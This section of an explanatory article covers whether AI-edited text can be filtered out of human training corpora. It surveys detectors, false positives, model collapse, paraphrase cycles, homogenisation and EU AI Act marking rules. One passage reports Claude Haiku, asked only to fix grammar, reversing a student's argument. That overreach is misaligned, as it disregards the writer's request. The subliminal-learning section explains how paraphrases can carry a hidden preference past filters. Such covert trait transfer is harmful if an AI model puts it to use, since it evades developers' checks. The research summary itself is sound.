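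The evidence that edited text stays close to human text in style is stronger. When a program had to sort texts into three groups by the 14 features, it mistook 32% of edited texts for human and under 6% for generated. Shan and colleagues also compared the style features with EditLens, using a version based on a small Llama model:

| Task | AUC, style features | AUC, EditLens | AUC, both combined |
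|---|---|---|---|
| Edited or human | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Edited or generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The two methods suit different policies. Someone who wants to remove edited text should use EditLens alone, because adding the style features makes the results worse. Someone who accepts edited text but not generated text should use the style features, because EditLens classified 27% of the edited texts as fully generated.

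Part of EditLens's advantage in recognising edited text probably comes from working with the words themselves, since none of the 14 features counts a particular word. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times.

The results for grammar correction are much weaker. They come from a single prompt, which asked the model to fix spelling, grammar and punctuation. EditLens classified 41.7% of the corrected texts as human, 57.3% as edited and 1.1% as generated. Across all 31 prompts, it classified only 5.2% as human. The style features hardly changed either. Entropy rose by 0.03, and lexical diversity fell by 0.30 instead of rising. Corrected spelling may explain some of that fall, because three different spellings of "definitely" count as three words until a checker reduces them to one.

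Even 57.3% may be too high for ordinary proofreading, because the grammar prompt, like the others, came with a target of changing at least 30% of the text, far more than most drafts need. EditLens recognised 98.9% of texts with an actual edit ratio between 60% and 80%, 88.0% of those between 20% and 40%, and only 46.8% of those with a ratio up to 20%.

### The source of the draft and the source of the wording

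A detector's score can depend more on who wrote the draft than on who chose the final words. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, present a detector of this kind. A language model calculates the probability of each token twice, once given all the preceding text and once given only the token just before. The earlier text usually makes the actual token more likely. The detector compares this gain with the gain the model expected at that position:

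deviation = log(p / q) − expected gain

p is the token's probability given all the preceding text, and q is its probability given only one token. Suppose just two tokens could come next, and the earlier text changes their probabilities from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.2. The first token's log probability rises by 0.69 and the second's falls by 1.10. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 1.10, or about 0.33. The deviation from this expected gain is 0.36 if the writer used the token that is now more likely, and −1.43 if the writer used the other. The detector adds up the deviations and scales the sum, and a high total suggests a machine-written draft.

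Tang and colleagues tested it on human texts, AI texts, human drafts edited by AI, and AI drafts that a model, a tool or a person had reworked to seem human. The AUC was 0.89 when they grouped the texts by who wrote the draft, and 0.66 when they grouped them by the collection's labels for human or AI wording.

How best to group texts for a human-only corpus depends on why the builder wants to exclude machine text. This detector would tend to classify the chatbot's version of the bread story, with its "patient guidance", as human, because a person wrote the draft. That would suit a builder who cares only about where the ideas came from, but not one worried about inheriting a machine's writing habits, since the model chose nearly all the words. The source of the draft is also harder to detect after editing. When Tang and colleagues considered only edited texts, the AUC for this task fell to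 0.77.

### Why human editing changes some scores and not others

A detector that responds to polished English rather than to machine editing will also flag the work of a good human editor. Bao and colleagues tested MixDetect for this problem on 86 essays that students had revised themselves. The average score was 0.01087 before revision and 0.01089 after. AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594, and each scored higher than both of the student's own versions.

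Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, found something quite different with other detectors. They used 135,389 documents, mostly academic papers and application essays, from Wordvice, a company whose editors correct the English of non-native writers. Each document came with the writer's version and the edited version. The researchers ran 13 detectors on both, although EditLens and MixDetect were not among them. (One of the researchers works at Wordvice.)

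The study calculated false positive rates using documents from 2018 to 2022, which it treats as human-written. The rates ranged from 0.0% for one detector to 100.0% for another on the same texts. Much of that range comes from the method of comparison, which converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted anything over 0.5 as AI. A detector that flags every document at that cut-off might do better at a different one, so the 100% mainly shows that 0.5 was a bad choice for that detector.

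The changes between the two versions of a document are more informative. Across all years, editing reduced the share of documents flagged by the detector MAGE from 19.2% to 8.5%. The same edits increased the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 24.9% to 29.5%, and by LastDE+, a related detector, from 20.1% to 25.9%. Heavier editing generally produced larger shifts, but the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in any detector's shifts.

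The two studies differ partly because their detectors measure different things. Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ calculate how predictable a text's words are to a language model. An editor who replaces a learner's unusual phrase with the usual one can make the text more predictable, which these detectors treat as a sign of machine writing. MixDetect's training material included many human texts alongside AI-edited versions of them. The two versions had much the same subject and ideas, so the training favoured signs of the model's editing over general polish.

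The human editing also differed, because the students revised their own essays in their own English, while Wordvice's editors rephrased other people's sentences as a native speaker would. The editors' work is much closer to what a language model does when asked to improve a text. MixDetect's training texts did not include pairs in which one person had edited another's English, so it was not trained to distinguish that kind of editing from a model's.

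The flat score therefore shows that MixDetect tolerates writers' own revisions, but not that it tolerates all human editing. Running MixDetect and EditLens on the Wordvice documents from before ChatGPT would test this directly. The test would be imperfect because Wordvice allows its editors to use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors, though it forbids AI rewriting.

False positives matter to a corpus even if they are rare, because they may not be spread evenly. Park and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors flagged non-native English more often than native English. They couldn't confirm this gap in their own data because they had no native writers for comparison. But if a corpus builder's detector has the same gap, the filter will remove a larger share of non-native English, and the corpus will lose some of the human variety it was meant to preserve.

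### A filter on a million documents

Suppose a builder has a million documents, of which people wrote 900,000 without a language model and a model edited the other 100,000. The assumed tenth is close to the share of web pages with signs of AI in Pew's sample, though Pew also counted generated pages. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, EditLens caught 91% of edited texts when the threshold allowed 5% false positives. At those rates, the filter would do the following:

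| | Documents | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-edited | 100,000 | 91,000 | 9,000 |
| Human | 900,000 | 45,000 | 855,000 |

The share of edited documents would fall from 10% to about 1%. But one in three of the 136,000 documents removed would be human. A 5% error rate produces so many mistakes because there are nine times as many human documents as edited ones.

A stricter threshold discards fewer human documents but misses more edited ones. At a 1% false positive rate, EditLens caught 76% of the edited texts. The same filter would then discard 9,000 human documents and leave 24,000 edited ones in the corpus. If human text is plentiful, the builder can use the looser setting, which loses one human document in twenty. In a language or subject with little text, that loss may be worse than keeping some edited documents.

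The filter would do much worse on lightly corrected text. If all 100,000 edited documents had an edit ratio of 20% or less, the detection rate would be closer to 47% at a similar threshold. The filter would catch 47,000 of them and miss 53,000, while still discarding about 45,000 human documents. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because lightly corrected and untouched texts receive overlapping scores, so the filter would remove more of both.

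A detector is easier to build if lightly corrected text counts as human. Lightly corrected documents that it leaves unflagged are then classified correctly, and a higher threshold would keep more human text from being flagged by mistake. Detectors are therefore more useful for enforcing a limit on heavy rewriting than a ban on every tool.

### The Marley Stevens case

A corpus builder loses one document out of many to a false positive, but a student can lose much more. Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, received a zero for a criminal justice paper in late 2023 after software from Turnitin, a company that checks student work for universities, flagged it as AI-written. She said she wrote the paper herself and used only the free version of Grammarly, for spelling and punctuation. The university put her on academic probation, and she said she also lost a scholarship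 because of the zero. Her TikTok videos about the case drew wide attention in early 2024.

The university declined to discuss her case, citing student privacy law. It said its teachers set out their rules on AI in the course documents and its code of conduct covers improper use. Turnitin said in its general guidance that its detector did not target corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation, and that Grammarly's ordinary corrections had not triggered the detector in most of Turnitin's own tests. Turnitin made an exception for Grammarly's generative features, introduced in March 2023.

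These accounts allow several explanations. Turnitin's detector may have flagged ordinary human writing, for reasons unrelated to Grammarly. The accepted suggestions may have changed more of the wording than Stevens realised. Or the paper may have contained generated text, as the university's decision implies. A detector's score can't settle which happened, because it is an estimate from the finished paper. The draft and a record of the changes would be much better evidence.

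### Labels for refined text and records of the writing

Some companies have added categories between human and AI. QuillBot's detector uses four labels: human-written, human-written and AI-refined, AI-generated, and AI-generated and AI-refined. The labels cover both who wrote the draft and whether AI then changed it.

The label "human-written and AI-refined" would spare a student like Stevens from being accused outright of generating a paper. It is less useful for a corpus, because QuillBot applies "refined" to the work of both grammar checkers and paraphrasers. A paper with three corrected verbs and one with every sentence reworded could get the same label, although most corpus builders would want to treat them differently. QuillBot also has a commercial interest in the category, since its paraphraser produces this kind of text.

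A writing log avoids guesswork by recording changes as they happen. Grammarly introduced one, called Authorship, in 2024. Once the writer switches it on in a program such as Google Docs or Microsoft Word, it tracks which text the writer typed, which they pasted from elsewhere, and which an AI tool generated or changed. It also records corrections from Grammarly and spelling checkers. Its report colours the text by source, gives the share from each source and can replay the writing process.

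With a log like this, a builder could calculate an edit ratio directly and distinguish a corrected plural from a generated paragraph. But a log starts only when the writer switches it on. It also records only the typing, not where the words came from, so someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it out will appear to have written it.

Access is a bigger obstacle for web text. The writer decides whether to share an Authorship report, while Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, stores the underlying data. A published page normally links to neither. A builder would have to ask writers for their reports one by one, or reach an agreement with Superhuman with the writers' consent. Superhuman would then be certifying how much its own product had changed the text, and it has also bought GPTZero, one of the detectors a builder might use to check.

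Google Docs stores a version history with each document and needs no extra software to do so. Anyone who can edit the document can usually open earlier versions, so a writer could give a builder the draft itself. The history shows when a passage appeared or changed, but not whether a suggestion from a rule, a language model or another person prompted the change. It is most useful for a writer who kept a complete draft before running any tool.

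## What happens to a model trained on corrected or paraphrased text

Every filter lets some edited documents into a corpus, so its builder needs to know how much harm they do. Researchers have trained well over a thousand models on text that other models generated, rephrased or slightly altered. Most of these researchers wanted to make better use of a limited supply of human text, not to study grammar checkers, so their experiments are better evidence about heavy rewriting than about light correction.

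### How rare content disappears

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of model collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They trained a model, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the cycle. The models got worse with each generation, and rare content disappeared first.

Rare phrases can disappear by chance alone when a model is trained on another model's output. Suppose one document in 500 contains a certain dialect phrase, and a model has learned that frequency exactly. If it generates 1,000 documents, the probability that none of them contains the phrase is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 14%. A model trained only on those documents would have no examples of the phrase and could not learn to produce it. Common phrases are very unlikely to disappear this way.

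The loss is permanent only if no new human text comes in. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the error stays limited if developers add generated text to the original human data and keep both. Writing tools differ from Shumailov's experiment in a similar way, because every edited document starts from a new draft. Each draft can bring the dialect phrase back, but whether the phrase reaches the corpus depends on how much of the draft the tool keeps.

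### Generated text mixed into human text

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues measured the damage after a single round of training. They trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on different mixtures of Dolma, a collection of mostly web pages that served as the human text, and Cosmopedia, a collection that a language model had generated from prompts.

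They tested the models by their perplexity on ordinary texts:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token))

P(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 24 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 24 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

| Share of generated text in training | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on emails |
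|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| 25% | 25.9 | 24.9 |
| 50% | 27.6 | 26.6 |
| 75% | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| 100% | 46.1 | 67.0 |

Most of the damage came from removing the last quarter of the human text. The average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning fell only slightly, from 41.7 with all human text to 40.3 with all generated text. The model trained on an even mixture scored 41.6.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to a lack of variety in the generated text. They used Llama-3-8B to measure the perplexity of individual documents, and found that human documents ranged from about 1 to over 100, while generated ones mostly stayed below 14. Selecting the generated documents that looked most like human text did not help much, because the generated set lacked the unusual documents found in human text.

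Cosmopedia's documents did not start as human drafts, so they belong at the far end of the scale. To find out what happens when a model alters human text without replacing it, the same researchers developed a way to edit single tokens.

### Replacing only the most predictable tokens

Their method, ToEdit, goes through a human text and has Llama-3-8B calculate the probability of each token from the text before it. The program then applies one rule:

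- If the probability is below 0.99, keep the token.
- If it is 0.99 or higher, draw a new token from the model's eight likeliest candidates for that position.

In the draft "She have lived in Leeds since ten years and like it very much", the model might assign a very high probability to "much" after "like it very", so the program could redraw that word. It would leave "have" and "since" alone because a model would give them low probabilities. The idea is that a model learns little from tokens it can already predict, so changing them adds variety without losing the rare words that make human text valuable.

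In one collection of 4.7 million tokens, 12.5% had a probability above 0.99. If replacements were drawn according to the model's probabilities, far fewer tokens would change, because the same token would be drawn again at least 99 times in 100. However, one of the paper's examples replaces "analyze the individual, non-repeated words elements present" with "quantify unique words". Swapping tokens one for one could not turn seven words into three, so it is unclear how closely the edited data followed the rule.

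The argument that such editing prevents collapse comes from a much simpler system than a language model. It is a linear model that learns to predict a number from d inputs, using T examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². If every round of training replaces all the answers with the previous model's predictions plus new noise, the error after n rounds is:

error = n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

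If each round edits only some of the answers, Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit that does not depend on the number of rounds:

error ≤ 2 × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, the fraction is 0.1. Twenty rounds of full replacement would give an error of 2, while editing would keep the error at or below 0.2.

The error stays bounded only under the assumption that no example is edited in more than one round. The original answers contain some noise, and all the edits together can add at most the same amount again, which explains the 2. The edited examples don't have to be predictable, and the limit would hold even if a model replaced every example once. The proof therefore gives some reassurance about a single round of editing of any depth, at least for linear models, but none about text that passes through a tool repeatedly.

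### How large the gains from token editing are

Zhu and colleagues then trained language models on original and edited versions of the same texts. OLMo-1B has about one billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B has about eight billion. "Further training" means continuing an existing model's pre-training on texts from one field. The figures are average scores over several tests.

| Training | Original text | Edited text |
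|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B from scratch | 32.75 | 33.11 |
| OLMo-1B, further training on biomedicine | 38.83 | 40.89 |
| OLMo-1B, further training on finance | 47.92 | 50.21 |
| OLMo-1B, further training on mathematics | 16.26 | 16.59 |
| Llama-3-8B, further training on biomedicine | 56.04 | 56.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, further training on finance | 71.40 | 72.24 |

The averages always favour the edited text, but most of the differences are too small to mean much. The model trained from scratch on edited text was close to guessing on several tests, scoring 54% on a test with two options and 26% on one with four. Two gains exceed two points, but another experiment in the paper casts doubt on them. In that experiment, training on biomedical text edited at the same threshold of 0.99, apparently with the same OLMo-1B model, gave an average of 38.69, slightly below the score for unedited text in the table.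 If two runs of the same method can differ by two points, a gain of two points is weak evidence of an improvement.

Editing these tokens appears to have done no visible harm. The same may not be true of grammar correction, which changes different words. *LM-Critic* (2021) found that language models tend to give ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities than grammatical ones. A corrector should therefore mostly change tokens to which a model assigns low probability, the same tokens that ToEdit leaves unchanged.

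Zhu and colleagues also tried the reverse of their rule. Replacing tokens with a probability of at most 0.1 lowered the biomedical average from 38.69 to 35.72, and replacing those at or below 0.01 lowered it to 37.46. About 35% of the tokens in the biomedical text were below 0.1, and most of them must have been correct, such as names, technical terms and the first words of new thoughts. The program replaced these along with any errors, which careful correction would not do. If the result applies to writing tools at all, it suggests that overcorrection can do harm.

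### Whole documents rephrased by a model

Some developers rephrase web pages on purpose before training models on them. Maini and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *Rephrasing the Web*, using a language model to rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They suggested mixing the rewritten pages with an equal amount of original text.

In a much larger test, reported in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from unfiltered Common Crawl pages, and Mistral-7B rewrote pages from the same source. The main training sets contained 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% rewritten text. They measured each model's average loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on texts from 14 fields and on Wikipedia articles.

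Training only on rewritten pages was no better than training only on the originals. A mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text did much better than either, reaching the same loss five to ten times faster when data was plentiful. For the Wikipedia-style version, the best share of rewritten text seemed to be about 30%, below the 50% Maini and colleagues had suggested. The 30% figure is approximate because the finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

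Text generated without a draft did worse here too. Kang and colleagues had Mistral-7B write textbook chapters seeded with words or outlines from web pages. Training on a mix with 67% textbook chapters gave a higher loss than training on web pages alone. A mix with 33% gave a lower loss than web pages alone, but only after about 20 billion tokens. The contrast with rephrasing suggests that starting from a human document helps, even if the model then changes nearly all its wording.

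These results contradict the strictest view of model collapse, from *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), that as little as 1% of generated text in the training data could cause it. Kang and colleagues saw no such decline with rephrased text, at least in one round of training and with models far smaller than the leading ones. Their larger models also tolerated a high share of rewritten text slightly less well than the smaller ones.

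This doesn't prove that paraphrased text is harmless, for two reasons. First, unfiltered web pages contain menus, advertising and garbled sentences, so rewriting them as clean prose removes rubbish as well as human style. Well-written articles have less to gain from rewriting. Second, loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are common. Kang and colleagues found that rewriting slightly narrowed the range of words, and a model could lose many rare words with little effect on its average loss.

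Rephrasing in this research also changes text more than most users of a paraphraser would expect. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes using a model to rewrite each web document as an English Wikipedia article. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals. Cutting 43% of the text surely removes some clutter, but it may remove content too.

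On present evidence, model collapse is a poor reason to exclude lightly corrected text. Light correction leaves most words unchanged, each document starts from a new draft, and even complete rewriting caused no measurable decline when enough original text remained in the corpus. Collapse becomes a serious concern when a model has chosen most of the wording in most of the corpus, especially if this is repeated over successive generations.

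### What fifteen paraphrases do to a sentence

A single text can also go through a tool many times. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, gave human-written sentences and paragraphs to several language models and had them paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. The wording soon began to alternate between two similar versions instead of drifting further from the original each time.

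GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rewrote a sentence about how the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, prevents 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, the phrase had become "dominating the minority". The eighth version used "overpowering" and the ninth returned to "dominating", but "steamrolling", the most vivid word in the sentence, didn't come back. The description of the filibuster also changed from "safeguard" to "protection" and back.

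The researchers measured the alternation by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average difference between a version and the version two rounds before

The difference is an edit distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so a τ of 1 would mean that versions two rounds apart were identical. For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Over successive rounds, each new version became easier to predict from the last, and a model's alternative paraphrases became more alike.

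The cycle continued even when Wang and colleagues alternated between four models. The perplexity of the other models' paraphrases, measured with Llama-3-8B, fell from round to round, which suggests that different models tend to produce similar wording. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73. Thousands of writers using different paraphrasers could therefore still end up with fewer different phrasings than they began with.

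The procedure exaggerates how fast this happens because the program chose the most likely of ten paraphrases at each step. Choosing one at random weakened the cycle. The researchers did not train a language model on the results, but they did train a small program to sort news articles by topic, using paraphrases as extra examples. Its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 83.8% with the most predictable paraphrases and to 84.4% with less predictable ones, so variety seemed to help even in this simple task.

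Repeated polishing, which is closer to what a writing assistant does, gave a τ of 0.86 on paragraphs, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing. The tasks did not include minimal correction, which should in principle behave differently because a tool that changed only errors would have nothing left to change after the first round. A tool that keeps suggesting changes to text it has already corrected is probably making stylistic choices.

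### Habits that any model can pick up

A new model can inherit an old one's habits simply by learning how often words occur. In the edited texts that Shan and colleagues studied, "notably" was 27 times as frequent as in human text. If such texts made up a tenth of a corpus and "notably" occurred at the human rate in the rest, its frequency in the whole corpus would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 27, or 3.6 times the human rate. A model trained on that corpus would use the word about that often.

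The concern that a model will inherit an editing tool's habits applies once the tool starts choosing words for style, which happens in fluency edits as well as full paraphrases. Changing "have lived" to "has lived" doesn't introduce a stylistic preference, but changing "like it very much" to "really enjoys it" does, and a million similar edits would make "really enjoys" more common. This is true regardless of which model did the editing or which model learns from the result.

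A rule-based checker with style rules can have the same effect, but a builder with access to those rules could at least look for the phrases they promote.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger kind of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. A model can acquire a preference from text that has nothing to do with that preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their procedure:

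1. The researchers give a model a hidden instruction such as "You love cats". This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuing a series of numbers, and discard any answer that refers to cats.
3. They train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

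Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored owls. The student then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, though a person reading the numbers could not have seen why.

The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. A rough explanation is that training changes the student's weights until the student produces the teacher's numbers. If both models started with the same weights, those changes partly overlap with the ones that would produce a preference for owls. In a model with different weights, the same numbers have no particular connection with owls.

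Transfer between different models may still be possible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that recent work achieved it when the teacher answered questions on a wide range of subjects. But such answers leave more room for ordinary hints, and an earlier version of that work still contained associations with the trait after filtering.

Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, pre-training, which changes all the weights, would be much less susceptible to the effect.

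### Paraphrases from a dolphin-loving model

Numbers are very different from a person's draft, so the most relevant test for a corpus builder uses paraphrases. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, then had it faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. The model produced 15 or 16 versions of each sentence.

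A second language model scored how well each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower out of 1. They also removed paraphrases containing telltale words, which for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "fin". They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

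| Teacher's favourite animal | Increase in the student's preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

Even after training on paraphrases of insults to dolphins, the student favoured dolphins by 18.1 points more than the comparison model. The teacher had sometimes softened or reversed the insult, for example by turning a sentence about taking money away from dolphins into one about "redirecting funds towards dolphins". But a check found only seven such cases among the accepted dolphin paraphrases, or 0.3%, which seems too few to explain the result.

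A paraphrase can therefore pass on a preference even if the meaning stays the same and nothing in the wording looks suspicious. A developer could not remove such text by searching for the preference. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced a text and testing that model directly.

The experiment is still very different from training on an ordinary corpus of edited writing. The student was a copy of the teacher and trained ten times on paraphrases that all came from that teacher, which had one strong, artificial preference. A new model in pre-training starts from its own random weights and trains on text from many tools. Claude, another language model, wrote the original sentences, so the experiment did not test human drafts. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals.

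Gisler and colleagues did not test correction either. In the minimal correction of the Leeds draft, the tool changed three of the 13 words, and there were few alternatives for any of them. A model passes on a hidden preference through the words it chooses, so a paraphraser, which chooses most of the words, should pass on far more of it. This is an inference from the set-up, not a measured result. The risk would be greatest for a builder who fine-tunes a model on text that a closely related model has paraphrased.

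### Whether assistants make writers sound alike

A corpus meant to record how people write should preserve the differences between writers. Its authors can become harder to tell apart even if it contains plenty of words overall. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that essays can become more alike in their claims, themes and examples as well as in their phrasing. A tool that only corrects grammar should affect only the phrasing.

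In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Essays by different people became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The added similarity came mainly from the text that InstructGPT contributed, and the parts people wrote themselves were no less varied.

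This last result links the loss of variety to the words the model contributed. If it holds more widely, a builder can use the share of words a tool chose to estimate roughly how much variety it removed. The result also suggests that post-training, which makes a model more useful as an assistant, can make its suggestions more uniform.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared texts that Indian and American participants wrote with and without suggestions from a language model. The Indian participants' unassisted texts were slightly more alike than the Americans'. Suggestions made texts more similar both within each group and between the two groups. A corpus of texts written with suggestions would therefore contain less of the difference between Indian and American writing, even if it included writers from both countries in the right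 proportions.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that access to story ideas from a language model made individual stories better but more alike. Their experiment is less relevant to editing, because the model supplied ideas before people wrote. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites a more relevant analysis of 880,000 texts. That analysis found that language models left the core content unchanged but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

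None of these experiments tests minimal correction on its own, so they don't measure how much variety a grammar checker removes. Suggestions for the next phrase can influence what a person goes on to say, whereas a grammar checker edits a sentence that already exists.

### Older tools and human editors

Standardisation predates language models. A spelling checker is meant to make different people spell a word the same way, and a publisher's house style does the same for commas and capitals. Suggestions from simpler software can also influence word choice. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, had people write captions for pictures with and without the kind of suggestions found on a phone keyboard. The captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted.

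Human editors also standardise text. Professional editing of learners' English in the Wordvice documents increased the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT, which responds to predictable wording. But people do not all standardise in the same direction. Bryant and Ng's ten annotators produced ten versions of one sentence, and an editor can replace a writer's unusual phrase with an unusual phrase of their own.

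A popular writing tool has far more influence on a web corpus than any single editor. One copy-editor who always replaces "start" with "begin" has too small an effect to measure, but a product that suggests the same change to tens of millions of users could shift the frequency of both words. The tool may vary its suggestions, but the paraphrasing experiments suggest that they will vary less than the choices of a crowd of people would.

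A linguist who wants to study writers' own spelling and grammar has to exclude text corrected by human copy editors or even by rule-based checkers. For someone who wants the variety of published English, correcting plain errors does much less damage than edits that make different writers' phrasing more alike.

### The experiment that would settle it

A brief search found no experiment that compared a language model trained on text corrected by a grammar checker with one trained on the uncorrected drafts. One may exist, but the studies described here are not a substitute for it, because they use ordinary human text as the baseline, and much of that text must already have passed through spelling and grammar checkers. Readers can safely infer from these studies that models learn well from text with the usual amount of correction, but not how a model trained on entirely uncorrected drafts would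 differ.

An experiment to measure how much each kind of correction matters would be simple to design. A builder could collect a large set of drafts and make three copies, leaving one unchanged, running one through a rule-based checker and having a language model correct the last. The builder would then train three models of the same size from scratch, one on each copy, and compare them. The main difficulty would be finding enough drafts, since people rarely publish them.

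The choice of test would also matter, because average loss could hide the main effect. Suppose a model trained on drafts gives "of" a probability of 0.02 after "could", and a model trained on corrected text gives it 0.0001. When "could of" appears, the second model's loss on "of" is higher by ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. If this happens once in 1,000 tokens, the average loss rises by 0.0053 and perplexity by about half a percent. On a test like the one Kang and colleagues used, the two models would look almost the same, although the second would almost never produce a common feature of human writing. The experiment would need to count such features directly, including dialect forms and rare phrases.

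## Where laws, publishers and data buyers draw the line

Without an experiment showing how much each kind of correction affects a model, a corpus builder may want to borrow an existing rule for separating assistance from generation. Copyright officials, lawmakers, publishers and volunteer editors have all written such rules since 2023, for their own purposes. Some rules depend on the kind of tool, some on the kind or amount of change, and others on who made the choices in the text.

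Laws, publishers and data buyers disagree most about paraphrasing. A novelist can run her whole manuscript through a paraphraser and publish it on Amazon without reporting any use of AI, while a Wikipedia editor breaks the site's rules if he paraphrases one paragraph of his own writing this way.

### The EU's exception for standard editing

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of text generators to mark their output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as generated or manipulated by a machine. There is an exception for light editing. As quoted by Search Engine Journal, the article exempts a system to the extent that it performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not "substantially alter the input data provided by the deployer or the semantics thereof". A deployer is a person or organisation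 that uses the system professionally.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what these phrases cover, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Standard editing means preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new, for instance by making small edits to grammar and readability. Editing is no longer standard if it makes material changes that affect the text's meaning, style or intent.

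The minimal correction of the Leeds draft ("She has lived in Leeds for ten years and likes it very much") therefore needs no mark. The fluency edit, which ends with "really enjoys it", probably needs none either, because the Commission also exempts minor stylistic polishing. The version with parks and friendly neighbours contains new content, so the provider must mark it.

Paraphrase is harder to classify. The Commission's examples of text that needs a mark include summaries, and paraphrases that change "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction. These examples don't clearly cover a faithful paraphrase, which changes the style and structure but keeps the meaning. The stricter reading, that it needs a mark too, seems better, because the definition of standard editing rules out material changes to meaning, style *or* intent. The Commission also treats an alteration as substantial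 if it significantly changes either the input or its meaning, and "Leeds has been her home for a decade, and she is very fond of it" replaces most of the draft's words. A provider could still argue otherwise, since the Commission wants each case assessed separately.

The Commission's final guidelines exempt AI translations from marking, although the law firm Covington described a draft that required it. A translation program chooses every word of the new text, so the exemption does not depend on how many words the machine chose. The Commission's stated aim is to protect people from deception and help them recognise artificial content, and it may have judged that a faithful translation carries little risk of deceiving them. For someone who wants to keep a model's word choices out of a corpus, a machine translation is no better than a full paraphrase.

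Heavy editing can also escape the duty if it is done in small steps. The guidelines leave out very short outputs such as single words, so a tool that offers synonyms one at a time may never have to mark anything, even if a writer accepts 200 of them. The exception also appears to depend on how much each output differs from its input, so every round of a repeated edit could count as minor even if the total change is large. Purely rule-based checkers may also be exempt, because the article covers only software that meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

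Whether an edit counts as standard editing doesn't depend on the user's request. Claude Haiku was told to fix only the grammar in a student's draft about self-driving cars, but it reversed the argument, which went beyond standard editing. A provider can't easily know in advance when this will happen, so it would have to compare each result with the draft or mark everything its model returns. Marking everything would make the mark useless for telling corrections from rewrites.

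### Why a missing mark proves little

A corpus builder could, in principle, use software to find these marks and discard the pages that carry them, but the timing limits how much that would help. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary of a recent amendment, explains that systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to start marking. That grace period covers the generative features Grammarly and QuillBot already offered. Text that a system produced before 2 August never needs a mark, so the duty can't help filter web pages published between 2022 and mid-2026.

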